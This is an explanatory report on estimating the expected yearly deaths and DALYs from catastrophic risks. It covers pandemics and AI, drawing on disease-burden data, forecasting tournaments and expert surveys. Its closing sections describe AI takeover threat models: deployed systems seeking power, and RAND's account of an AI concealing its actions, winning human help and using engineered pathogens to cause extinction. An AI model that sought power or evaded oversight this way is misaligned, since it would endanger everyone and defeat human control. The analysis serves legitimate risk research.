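# Expected-burden measures for catastrophic risks in setting research priorities

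## What disease-burden figures measure, and why future catastrophes are missing from them

An expected-burden measure is an estimate of the yearly deaths, or years of healthy life lost, to expect from an event that may never happen. The analyst lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the loss in each by its probability, and adds up the products. Insurers have long used this method. Health economists have applied it to influenza pandemics, and philosophers and forecasters have put probabilities on larger disasters, including human extinction, from causes such as engineered diseases, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The measure is meant to let research funders compare these risks with existing diseases. A government or foundation can look up the yearly burden of malaria or heart disease, but it will usually find no figure in the same units for a catastrophe that has yet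 to occur.

Available disease-burden figures come mostly from the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), a recurring worldwide estimate of deaths and health loss by cause. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington leads the work, with more than 14,000 collaborators, and each round re-estimates the whole series back to 1990. *The Lancet* published the 2023 round in October 2025. Burden figures have been used to set priorities for about as long as the GBD has existed. *Global health 2050* (Jamison, Summers and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the World Bank devoted its 1993 World Development Report to health and advised finance ministers and donors to spend on cost-effective measures against high-burden diseases.

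### The disability-adjusted life-year

The GBD's main unit is the disability-adjusted life-year (DALY). One DALY is one lost year of healthy life, and it is the sum of two parts:

DALYs = years of life lost (YLL) + years lived with disability (YLD)

Years of life lost (YLL) are the number of deaths multiplied by the standard life expectancy remaining at the age of death. If that remaining life expectancy is 30 years at age 60, one death at 60 adds 30 YLL, while a death at 90 adds only a few.

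The standard life expectancy is deliberately high. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (GBD 2023 Causes of Death Collaborators, 2025) bases it on the lowest death rate observed in any country at each age, so the table describes a population at least as long-lived as any real one. The same table applies everywhere, so a death at 60 counts for the same number of years in Chad as in Japan. As a result, YLL usually overstate the years gained by preventing a death. A person of 60 who survives a heart attack in a poor country will not, on average, live the full 30 years, because death rates from other causes there are higher than those in the table.

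Years lived with disability cover the people who are ill or injured but alive. GBD researchers multiply the number of people with a condition by a disability weight, which runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state equivalent to death. The 2010 round gave a moderate episode of depression a weight of about 0.4, so five people who spend a whole year in that state add 2 YLD. Where one person has several conditions, the researchers combine the weights by multiplication, which keeps the total for any one person below 1. (Early rounds also counted future years for less than present ones; current rounds do not.)

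The split between years of life lost to early death and years lived with disability (YLD) differs greatly by cause. Low back pain accounted for 70.4 million DALYs in 2023, nearly as many as road injuries, and all of them were YLD. Ischaemic heart disease, the narrowing of the arteries that leads to heart attacks, accounted for 193 million, of which only 10 million were YLD.

### The scale of the burden in 2023

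About 60.0 million people died in 2023. Death and illness together cost 2.80 billion DALYs, according to the GBD 2023 Disease and Injury and Risk Factor Collaborators (2025), in *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*, with a 95% uncertainty interval of 2.57 to 3.08 billion. Years of life lost made up 1.81 billion of the total and years lived with disability 990 million. Dividing the years of life lost by the deaths gives about 30 years per death. Five causes led the list:

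| Cause | DALYs in 2023 (millions) | 95% uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ischaemic heart disease | 193 | 176 to 209 |
| Neonatal disorders | 170 | 159 to 183 |
| Stroke | 157 | 141 to 172 |
| Lower respiratory infections | 98.7 | 87.7 to 112 |
| Diabetes | 90.2 | 75.2 to 107 |

The ranking of causes depends on the unit. Neonatal disorders, which kill in the first weeks of life, ranked fifth in 2023 by age-standardised death rate (the death rate adjusted for differences in populations' ages). They ranked first by years of life lost, because each newborn's death counts as the loss of almost a full standard lifetime. For the same reason, a catastrophe that killed people of all ages would add more DALYs per death than a disease of old age.

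### A record of past years

The tables estimate what has already happened. For 2019, they show no deaths from COVID-19. The Causes of Death Collaborators estimate that the disease killed 5.47 million people in 2020 and 9.42 million in 2021, when it ranked first in the world by age-standardised death rate, ahead of heart disease and stroke. They put deaths at 2.36 million in 2022 and 797,000 in 2023, when the disease ranked 20th. These rankings describe each year fairly, but they do not indicate the chance that another virus will do the same, and the tables for 2019, 2021 and 2023 had no row for that chance.

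The same is true of other rare events. The GBD records 9,000 deaths from exposure to forces of nature, such as earthquakes and floods, in 2000 and 88,600 in 2023, although the danger of living on a fault line did not grow tenfold in that time. It also records 159,000 deaths from conflict and terrorism in 2023. A nuclear war would be counted in that category in the year it took place, and until then it contributes zero.

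Averaging over many years solves this problem only for hazards that occur often. The GBD series runs from 1990 to 2023, and COVID-19's 18.0 million deaths spread over those 34 years come to about 530,000 a year. But an analyst who took the same average in 2019 would have got zero, although the threat was close. For hazards that occur once in a century, the average depends mostly on whether the period includes the event, and for those that have never occurred it is always zero.

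The GBD's own forecasts do not close the gap either. Vollset, Ababneh and colleagues (2024), in *Burden of disease scenarios for 204 countries and territories, 2022–2050*, project 359 causes of death and illness from trends in education, income, fertility and exposure to known risks. The leading causes they project for 2050 are all familiar ones, namely ischaemic heart disease, stroke, diabetes and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Because they lack good data on COVID-19 after 2021, they assume a straight-line fall to zero by 2030. They acknowledge that their framework does not cover every possible future threat to health. They aim to help health systems plan for growing and ageing populations, which is a different task from estimating the expected burden of a disaster.

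### Expected burden

The alternative is to count the risk itself. Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017), in *Pandemic risk*, define expected annual losses as the loss from a pandemic of a given severity, multiplied by the probability of such a pandemic in the coming year, and summed across all severities. The same definition serves for any hazard:

expected burden per year = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ

Each L is the number of deaths or DALYs in one possible outcome, and each p is the chance of that outcome in the year.

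A rough calculation shows what an entry for future pandemics might look like in a disease-burden table. *Born Too Soon*, a report on preterm birth, repeats an estimate that the world has a 23% chance of another pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 within ten years. If such a pandemic killed 18.0 million people, the expected toll would be 4.1 million deaths over the decade, or about 410,000 a year. Interpersonal violence killed a similar number of people in 2023 (436,000).

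This sum uses a single severity and leaves out anything worse. Fan and colleagues include the whole range of severities, though only for influenza, and estimate about 720,000 expected deaths a year. Most of their expected loss comes from rare, severe pandemics, so the omission matters. They call their estimates relatively crude, but a crude figure in the hundreds of thousands is probably closer to the truth than the zero that a table of past deaths implies.

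Fan and colleagues took the approach from actuaries, who use it to set premiums for flood and health insurance. Separately, the philosophers John Leslie, in the 1990s, and Nick Bostrom, in the early 2000s, were among the first to put rough probabilities on human extinction. Research funders would want such figures because without them they tend to choose whichever hazard struck most recently or is easiest to picture. The Ebola outbreak of 2013–2016 in western Africa killed about 11,300 people, and a severe influenza pandemic might kill 2,500 times as many but is much less likely in any given year. Expected burden puts the two on one scale. Jamison and colleagues, whose commission found "exceptionally high ongoing levels of mortality risk from pandemics", argue that the world does far too little to prepare for the next pandemic.

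### Three kinds of catastrophe

Writers on the largest risks use several terms that overlap, and an estimate for one of them cannot stand in for another.

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity, though sources differ on how large. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest in which experts and people with a measured record of accurate forecasting estimated such risks, set the threshold at 10%. With a world population of about 8 billion, that is some 800 million deaths, as many people as now die from all causes in 13 years. COVID-19 killed roughly 0.2% of humanity over four years. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed at least 1.1% according to Fan and colleagues, who think the true share was probably far higher.

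Extinction is the death of all humans, although some forecast questions also count an outcome in which a few thousand survive. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover or a tyranny that nobody can ever overturn. Because such a tyranny need not kill anyone, it could be an existential catastrophe and still add few or no DALYs. A war that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt.

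### What a burden figure leaves open

Debates about priorities often confuse how large a burden is with how much of it money could remove and how much the next dollar of research would achieve. Expected burden measures only the size of the burden.

The removable part of a burden can be much smaller than the whole. The Disease and Injury and Risk Factor Collaborators attribute 1.27 billion of the DALYs in 2023, about 45%, to 88 modifiable risk factors such as high blood pressure, smoking and polluted air. This estimate compares people's actual exposure with the lowest theoretically possible exposure, which no budget could secure for everyone. Vollset and colleagues model a scenario closer to a real programme, in which the world phases out a narrower set of risks by 2050, including smoking, unsafe water and childhood malnutrition. This scenario is still very ambitious, but it lowers DALYs in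 2050 by only 15.4%.

A burden can also be small because people are spending money to keep it small. The death rate from measles fell from 18.1 per 100,000 in 1990 to 2.2 in 2023, and the disease now ranks 55th in DALYs. If a health ministry stopped vaccinating because of that low rank, the burden would soon rise. Fan and colleagues describe a similar danger with malaria. As cases become rarer, the disease gets less attention from politicians and funders, and some governments may have cut back control too early.

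The value of additional research funding depends on how ready the science is, how many teams are already at work, and whether the best projects have funding, none of which burden tables include. As of 2013 there was no malaria vaccine. By 2024, as Jamison and colleagues note, two partially successful ones had been approved. Malaria accounted for 51.6 million DALYs in 2023, but a funder cannot tell from that figure alone whether another million dollars would bring a better vaccine sooner.

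The same holds for hazards that have never struck. Suppose a pandemic and a giant volcanic eruption each carried an expected burden of 700,000 deaths a year. If vaccine research could halve the pandemic's toll and nothing could prevent the eruption, a prevention budget would do far more good spent on the pandemic, even though the burdens are equal. Likewise, a high expected burden from AI would show that the stakes are large, but funders would still need separate evidence on whether safety research lowers the risk, and by how much per dollar.

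## Converting a chance of catastrophe into expected deaths and DALYs per year

Forecasters usually state the chance of a catastrophe over a long period, such as a century or the years to 2100, while burden tables count deaths in a single year. To compare the two, an analyst has to convert the forecast into an annual risk, multiply it by an estimated death toll, and convert the expected deaths into years of life lost. The calculation is short, but a mistake can change the result by a factor of ten or a hundred.

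### The four steps

The first step is to find the annual risk. Write P for the cumulative risk over T years and h for the annual risk. Humanity gets through the whole period only if it gets through every year of it, so if the risk is the same each year, (1 − h)^T = 1 − P. Solving for h gives:

h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

For small risks, dividing P by T gives almost the same answer as the formula. A 1% risk over 100 years is 0.01005% a year by the formula and 0.01% by division. The gap widens as the risk grows. A 50% risk over 100 years is 0.69% a year by the formula and 0.5% by division. The difference also matters for events that can recur. By division, a 23% chance of another COVID-sized pandemic within ten years gives about 410,000 expected deaths a year. The formula gives an annual risk of 2.6% and about 460,000 expected deaths, because it allows for a second such pandemic in the same decade.

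T has to run from the date of the forecast. A forecast made in 2022 for the period to 2100 covers 78 years, so a 1% risk over that period is 28% higher per year than the same risk over a century. The formula also spreads the risk evenly across the years, which may be reasonable for asteroid strikes but is less so for a hazard that depends on a changing technology.

The second step is to divide the possible outcomes into bands of severity that do not overlap. Each band has its own annual risk, h, and its own average share of humanity killed, s. With N for world population, the expected-burden sum becomes:

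expected deaths per year = N × (h₁s₁ + h₂s₂ + … + hₙsₙ)

The third step turns deaths into years of life lost, using the life expectancy remaining at each age of death. Global studies usually take this from a standard table, while national studies often use local figures (Turner, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*). Subtracting a person's age from life expectancy at birth underestimates the years remaining, because anyone who has reached a given age has already survived the earlier risks. World life expectancy at birth is about 73, so subtraction would give an 80-year-old about −7 years, while the GBD table gives about 13 (Madden, 2026, *Covid-19 related excess mortality*).

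The DALY total also includes disability among the survivors, for as many years as they live with it. Suppose a war killed a tenth of humanity, or 820 million people, and left a billion survivors in moderate depression for five years. At 50 DALYs per death, the deaths would account for 41 billion DALYs. With a disability weight of 0.4, the survivors' depression would add 2 billion, or about 5%. When a catastrophe kills on this scale, disability is likely to add little unless it is severe and lasts for decades. The analyst then multiplies the total by the annual probability of such a war.

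### A worked case: 1% per century

Take a 1% risk of human extinction per century and a population of 8.2 billion. The 1% is only an illustration, not an estimate for AI or any other cause. There is one band, in which everyone dies, and no survivors to live with a disability:

8.2 billion × 0.0001005 = 824,000 expected deaths a year

824,000 × 50 years = 41 million DALYs a year

The figure of 824,000 deaths per year is an average over two possible outcomes, and no actual year would have that death toll. In any given year, the hazard has a 99.99% chance of killing nobody and a 0.01% chance of killing 8.2 billion people.

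The figure of 50 years per death needs checking against the ages of people now alive. *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, by Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, uses a pandemic model to give expected deaths at each age as both a count and a rate. Dividing the count by the rate gives the number of people in each age group. The GBD table used by Madden gives about 69 remaining years of life at age 20 and about 26 at age 65. The values below are approximate because they are interpolated between such points.

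| Age | People in 2020 (millions) | Standard years left at the midpoint | Expected pandemic deaths a year (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 1,380 | 84 | 266 |
| 10–19 | 1,240 | 74 | 110 |
| 20–39 | 2,370 | 59 | 710 |
| 40–59 | 1,770 | 40 | 530 |
| 60–79 | 900 | 22 | 620 |
| 80 and over | 150 | 10 | 220 |

The population-weighted average of years left is about 56, so 50 is a cautious round number. Using 56 would raise the total from 41 to 46 million DALYs. Some caution is reasonable because the standard table overstates how long most people would live.

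### Why the unit matters

The average death in 2023 resulted in about 30 lost years of life. Most people who die in an ordinary year are old, and according to *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories*, the mean age at death in 2023 was 63.4. Extinction would kill people at their current ages, which average about 33 (see the table above), so the average death would result in nearly twice as many lost years.

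Pandemics fall in between. Weighting the years left at each age by the deaths in the last column of the table gives an average of about 45 years of life lost per death. The figure for a single pandemic could be well above or below that. COVID-19 killed mostly old people, while the influenza of 1918 killed many young adults, and a death at 20 takes away about five times as many years of life as a death at 80.

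A catastrophe therefore tends to rank higher among causes of death when the ranking uses years of life lost instead of deaths. The 824,000 expected deaths in the example equal 1.4% of all deaths in 2023, but the 41 million years equal 2.3% of all years of life lost. The share falls to 1.5% of all DALYs, because DALYs also include years lived with disability, and extinction adds nothing to those. Low back pain, which causes no deaths, has a larger DALY burden than the extinction risk in this example.

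### The influenza model

The influenza estimate by Fan and colleagues shows how the method works when there is some historical data. They measure a pandemic's severity in deaths per 10,000 people. Their longer account lists six influenza pandemics since 1700 that each killed between 3 and 8 people per 10,000, and one, in 1918–1920, that killed between 110 and 270. They set the threshold between moderate and severe pandemics at 10, which falls in the gap between the 1918–1920 pandemic and the other six.

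| | Moderate pandemic | Severe pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 10,000 people | under 10 | over 10 |
| Annual chance | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Average deaths per 10,000 | 2.5 | 58 |
| Expected deaths a year | 37,000 | 680,000 |

Together the two bands give about 720,000 expected deaths a year. Fan and colleagues based the chance of a moderate pandemic on the historical rate of two per century. A single severe pandemic in three centuries is too little evidence to estimate a frequency, so for the severe band they used a model built for insurers by AIR Worldwide, a firm that simulates disasters.

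From the published results of that model they fitted an exceedance curve, which gives the annual chance of a pandemic at least as bad as any chosen severity. With their fitted values, the curve is:

r(s) = (1 + 5.4s)^(−4/3)

Here s is the number of deaths per 10,000 people in the United States, the only country for which they had enough data. They scaled the results up to the world, assuming much higher death rates in poorer countries. At s = 4, which they treat as equivalent to the worldwide threshold of 10, the curve gives one pandemic in 63 years, or a 1.6% chance each year.

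The curve is fat-tailed, meaning that it falls slowly as s increases. At s = 30, which might mean 100 million deaths worldwide, it gives one pandemic in 875 years, close to AIR's own figure of one in 1,000. An exponential curve, a common choice for less extreme risks, would give one in 27 million years. Because the fat-tailed curve falls so slowly, severe pandemics account for about 95% of the expected deaths even though moderate ones are more frequent.

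Fan and colleagues give a range of 430,000 to 1 million deaths a year. They chose the width of that range, 40% either way, by judgement rather than by statistical calculation. They report that their findings are sensitive to the assumed frequency and severity of pandemics. They also leave out nonfatal illness.

Fan and colleagues then put a price on the deaths, starting from the value of a statistical life (VSL), the sum a government will spend to prevent one expected death, inferred from what people pay for small cuts in risk. The result is $490 billion a year, which they round to $500 billion, or about 0.6% of world income. In an earlier version, *The Inclusive Cost of Pandemic Influenza Risk*, Fan, Jamison and Summers (2016) add $80 billion of lost income and reach $570 billion, or 0.7%. For comparison, they cite estimates that global warming costs 0.2% to 2% of income.

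Converting deaths into dollars gives more weight to deaths in richer countries, because the value of a statistical life (VSL) rises with income. Dividing the dollar losses by the expected deaths in Fan and colleagues gives about $6.4 million per death in high-income countries and about $56,000 in low-income ones. High-income countries have 4% of the expected deaths but 37% of the dollar loss. DALYs count two deaths at the same age equally wherever they happen, so a funder may rank risks differently in dollars than in DALYs.

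### Why later estimates are higher

More recent work puts the expected toll of pandemics at 2.5 million deaths a year, more than three times the influenza figure. Jamison and colleagues compare this with the current deaths from HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria combined. The number comes from the model by Madhav and colleagues, which the Center for Global Development, a think tank, first published as a working paper. That work was also background research for Jamison's commission, so the two reports contain a single estimate. Jamison also co-wrote both reports and the influenza study.

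Madhav and colleagues simulated 100,000 versions of the coming year. In each simulation, viruses pass from animals to people and may then spread through a model of the world's population. The model includes travel, medical technology and public-health measures. Influenza accounts for 1.6 million of the expected deaths and new coronaviruses for 0.9 million. A separate set of simulations for Ebola and similar diseases adds 26,000.

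Adding coronaviruses explains about half of the increase over Fan and colleagues' estimate. The rest comes from influenza, whose expected toll more than doubled. Population growth explains little of that rise. Madhav and colleagues cite new data, changes to the model and corrections for deaths that health systems fail to report.

Most of the difference comes from the estimates of how often severe pandemics occur. Fan and colleagues put the annual chance of a pandemic that kills more than about 7 million people at 1.6%, while Madhav and colleagues put the annual chance of one that kills more than 8 million at 4.5%. Their estimates of the average death toll of such a pandemic are much closer, at roughly 43 million and 53 million.

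At 45 years per death, the newer estimate comes to about 110 million years of life lost annually. That would place pandemics fourth in the GBD ranking for 2023, below stroke and above lower respiratory infections, without counting disability among survivors.

The higher figure is uncertain. Fan and colleagues noted that an earlier version of the same modelling work gave a total well below 720,000, so the modellers' estimate has more than tripled. Some of the increase reflects what they learned about coronaviruses from COVID-19, but outsiders cannot check how much, because Ginkgo Bioworks, the company that employed most of the authors, owns most of the data and code. About 40% of the expected deaths come from pandemics so severe that the model produces them less than once in 200 years, and there is almost no historical evidence to test that part of the estimate.

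Researchers at the University of Leeds raise a different objection in REPPARE's *When models and reality clash* (2024). They argue that the recorded rise in outbreaks partly reflects better detection, and that medicine has become much better at preventing deaths from infection. This is a fair criticism of the claim that pandemic risk is rising, but it weakens the figure of 2.5 million less, because the simulations include modern medicine and the projections hold the risk constant.

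Averaging past deaths requires no model, but the result depends heavily on where the record starts. Bernstein and colleagues (2022) took outbreaks since 1918, scaled the deaths to today's population and found an average of 3.3 million a year. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks*, a critique of such estimates, points out that including the 1918 influenza raised that average almost tenfold. A reasonable reading of all this work is an expected burden of several hundred thousand to a few million deaths a year. The difference between 720,000 and 2.5 million should not be the sole basis for a budget decision.

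### Common errors

The most damaging error is to treat a cumulative risk as an annual one. If an analyst took a 1% risk of extinction per century as 1% a year, the expected toll would be 82 million deaths a year. This mistake is easy to spot because the result exceeds the number of people who died of all causes in 2023. It is harder to spot with a ten-year forecast. The 4.1 million expected deaths from another COVID-sized pandemic are the toll for a decade, but they would look plausible as a yearly figure.

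Forecasts for different periods can also agree even when their probabilities look inconsistent. Madhav and colleagues estimate the chance of a pandemic with at least 10 million deaths at 4.2% in one year, 35% in ten years and 66% in 25 years. The conversion formula gives about the same annual risk for all three.

Double counting is another common mistake. A forecast of global catastrophe covers every death toll above its threshold, so it already includes extinction. Suppose forecasters put the risk of losing at least 10% of humanity at 5% per century and the risk of extinction at 1%. These risks equal 0.051% and 0.010% a year, which leaves 0.041% for catastrophes short of extinction. If those kill a quarter of humanity on average, they add about 845,000 expected deaths a year to the 824,000 from extinction, for a total of 1.67 million. Without the subtraction, the total would be 1.88 million.

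The average loss of a quarter in that example is an assumption. The 10% in the forecast question is the smallest loss that qualifies, so using it as the average would understate the burden, cutting the estimate from 845,000 to 338,000.

The pandemic model shows how much this matters in practice. Madhav and colleagues publish the annual chance of exceeding four death tolls, and subtracting each chance from the one before gives the chance of landing in each band:

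| Deaths | Annual chance | Expected deaths a year, using the lowest toll in the band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 million | 2.1% | 21,000 |
| 10 to 25 million | 1.6% | 160,000 |
| 25 to 100 million | 2.0% | 500,000 |
| Over 100 million | 0.6% | 600,000 |

The last column totals 1.28 million, about half the full model's 2.5 million. Much of the shortfall is in the top band, where the average toll is about 180 million deaths rather than 100 million.

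A death toll used as a threshold also has to match the way the model counts deaths. Madhav and colleagues put the annual chance of a pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 at 2–3%, and cite 6.5 million reported deaths. But their own results give a 4.5% chance of more than 8 million deaths and a 2.6% chance of more than 25 million. The 2–3% figure fits the 26 million excess deaths (deaths above the number expected without the pandemic) that Jamison and colleagues attribute to COVID-19, not the reported count.

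Fan and colleagues seem to have made a subtler threshold error that undercounts deaths from severe pandemics. They use the area under the exceedance curve beyond a threshold as the whole contribution of these pandemics, but that area includes only deaths in excess of the threshold. It leaves out the first 10 deaths per 10,000 people in each severe pandemic. With a 1.6% annual chance of a severe pandemic and a population of 7.35 billion, including those deaths would add at least 118,000 expected deaths a year and raise the total from 720,000 to about 840,000, which is still within the range they give.

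## Choosing the probability

The 1% per century in the worked example was a placeholder. For pandemics, an analyst can estimate the probability by fitting a curve to past outbreaks. AI has never caused a global catastrophe, so the main options are to survey experts, run a forecasting tournament, use the frequency of comparable events, or work out the steps that would lead to disaster. The estimates range from a small fraction of 1% to near certainty, and the expected burden varies almost in proportion.

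### The newest figures

The most recent panel forecasts are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute questioned its standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. One question was how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The panel answered for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

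| Median expert forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Calculating an expected burden requires a single probability, so the analyst must also judge how likely rapid progress is. If the two scenarios were equally likely and nothing lay between them, the risk by 2100 would be about 6%. With an 80% chance of rapid progress, it would be about 8.4%. In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause at 15%.

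The largest body of opinion from AI researchers dates from 2023, when the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Of these, 1,321 gave a probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the answers and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

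Kauk also asked 241 AI language models the same question, and their median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. This agreement adds little evidence. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. An analyst who added the models' answers to the human forecasts would probably count some opinions twice.

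Well-known individuals disagree even more than the survey respondents. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01%, for the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It gives 20% for Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer, and 10–25% for Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. These numbers do not all describe the same event. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Bengio on the chance that AI "turns out catastrophic", and Amodei on the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Neither phrase specifies a death toll, so these two figures cannot be used directly in an expected-burden calculation.

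### What surveys can and cannot capture

A survey is cheap and can reach thousands of specialists, but most respondents answer quickly and have nothing to gain from being right. The result also depends heavily on who chooses to take part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of an audience at Harvard to a slightly altered version of the 2023 question. Before the event, which was about AI risk, their mean answer was 50.5%, three times the researchers' mean. Part of the gap may come from the new wording and two more years of AI progress, but people who go to such an event are likely to be worried already. The same selection can affect expert surveys, though less severely.

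Many people also have trouble with small probabilities. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, interviewed Karger, an economist who directs research at the Forecasting Research Institute. His team had asked several hundred members of the public for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. When the team asked the same people again after showing them the true probabilities of some rare events, the median fell to one in 30 million.

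The second answer is not necessarily the correct one. When the researchers removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several people chose the lowest that remained, perhaps meaning only that the risk was very small. The experiment does show that an answer of 1% or 2% can mean "unlikely" rather than a considered estimate, which matters a great deal when someone multiplies it by 8 billion lives. Karger's team had not tried the same test on experts or superforecasters.

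### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 to get more careful answers. It had 169 forecasters, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts in AI, nuclear war, biology and other fields. The organisers spent about six months writing definitions so that everyone would forecast the same events.

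The participants first made their forecasts alone. They then revised them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. The organisers offered cash prizes for the most useful written arguments.

Nobody can wait until 2100 to pay the most accurate forecaster. For questions beyond 2030 the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict what the other experts and superforecasters will say and earn a higher score the closer they come. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports these final medians for AI:

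| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since the forecasts closed a month before the release of ChatGPT, but they are still the best source for comparing the two groups on identical questions. Over months of argument, the AI experts lowered their probability of extinction by 2100 from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters lowered theirs from 0.5% to 0.38%, which left an eightfold gap. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views.

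Each group has a plausible bias. People who fear AI are more likely to make a career of studying its dangers, and Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how worried other forecasters were. Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-range questions about topics such as elections and prices, where predicting little change is usually right. The habit of expecting little change could lead them to underrate something new.

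Reciprocal scoring may have its own bias, because it rewards knowing what other people think. The AI experts with the best scores gave a median of only 0.24% for extinction by 2100, but there were only five of them. Their good scores could also reflect familiarity with the other participants as much as insight into AI. Hadshar notes that superforecasters did better overall because they were good at predicting one another, and they are a small community that often discusses forecasts.

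The AI experts gave a probability of 12% in 2022, which is higher than the 10% that the 2026 panel gave even for rapid progress. This is weak evidence that experts have become less worried, because the two panels had different members and the 2026 figure assumes rapid progress.

### Base rates from reference classes

Another approach is to find a class of past events that an AI catastrophe would resemble and start from how often those events ended badly. Biosecurity researchers have done this with past biological attacks. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects comparisons for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all kinds of mental work. The table gives some of its estimates for a 50-year period.

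| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species that die out when a far more intelligent one arrives | 0% | 67% | 6.69% | 0.52% |
| Extinction from a threatening new invention | 0.61% | 6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Products with a serious defect | almost 0% | 58.5% | 2.29% | 0.065% |
| Human extinction from known threats, such as asteroids | 0% | 0.056% | 0.0054% | 0.0004% |

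The row for inventions needs some explanation, since no invention has ever caused human extinction and the observed rate is zero. Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical correction, which in effect adds half a catastrophe and half a harmless invention to the record. After n threatening inventions without an extinction, the estimated risk from the next one is:

0.5 / (n + 1)

An analyst who counts nine threatening inventions in history gets a probability of 5%, while one who counts 99 gets 0.5%. The estimate therefore depends on where the analyst draws the line between threatening and ordinary inventions. The record is also biased towards safety, because nobody would be alive to count the inventions if one of them had caused extinction.

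Across all the classes, Freitas-Groff estimates the chance of extinction from AGI by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. One objection is that each side in a dispute can pick the class that suits it, so a sceptic will choose asteroids and a pessimist will choose the large animals that died out soon after humans reached their continents. Freitas-Groff accepts that the choice is partly a judgement, but replies that some classes fit better than others and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a high or low estimate rests on. That seems right, provided the result is used only as a starting point, which is how Freitas-Groff intends it.

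### Working through the steps

An analyst can also split the catastrophe into stages, estimate the chance of each stage given the ones before it, and multiply. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this for the years to 2070. The first four steps, as Hadshar lists them, are:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically at a high level (65%).
- There are strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
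- Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway (40%).
- Some deployed systems do seek power, with very large effects, such as more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65, or about 14%. Extending the estimate to an existential catastrophe lowers it to 5%.

This method lets a critic see exactly where to disagree, but modest errors multiply. If all four of Carlsmith's figures were ten points too low, the true product would be 25%, and if all were ten points too high, it would be 6%. A long chain of steps can also push the estimate too low, because the analyst may overlook other routes to the same disaster or forget that each figure should assume the earlier steps have already happened. A vivid story can push it too high, because each step sounds more likely when described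 in detail.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, studied the final stage without putting a probability on it. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or changes to the climate, not whether it would want to.

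They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not cause human extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the smoke and fallout would most likely leave survivors who could rebuild. Disease was a more plausible cause. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, but a combination of pathogens might come close to killing everyone it reached. The AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, but a few hundred megatons of much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable.

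The team judged that in all these cases an AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to win human help and hide its actions for long enough, and the ability to keep running after society collapsed. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about and could not happen by accident, but is not impossible.

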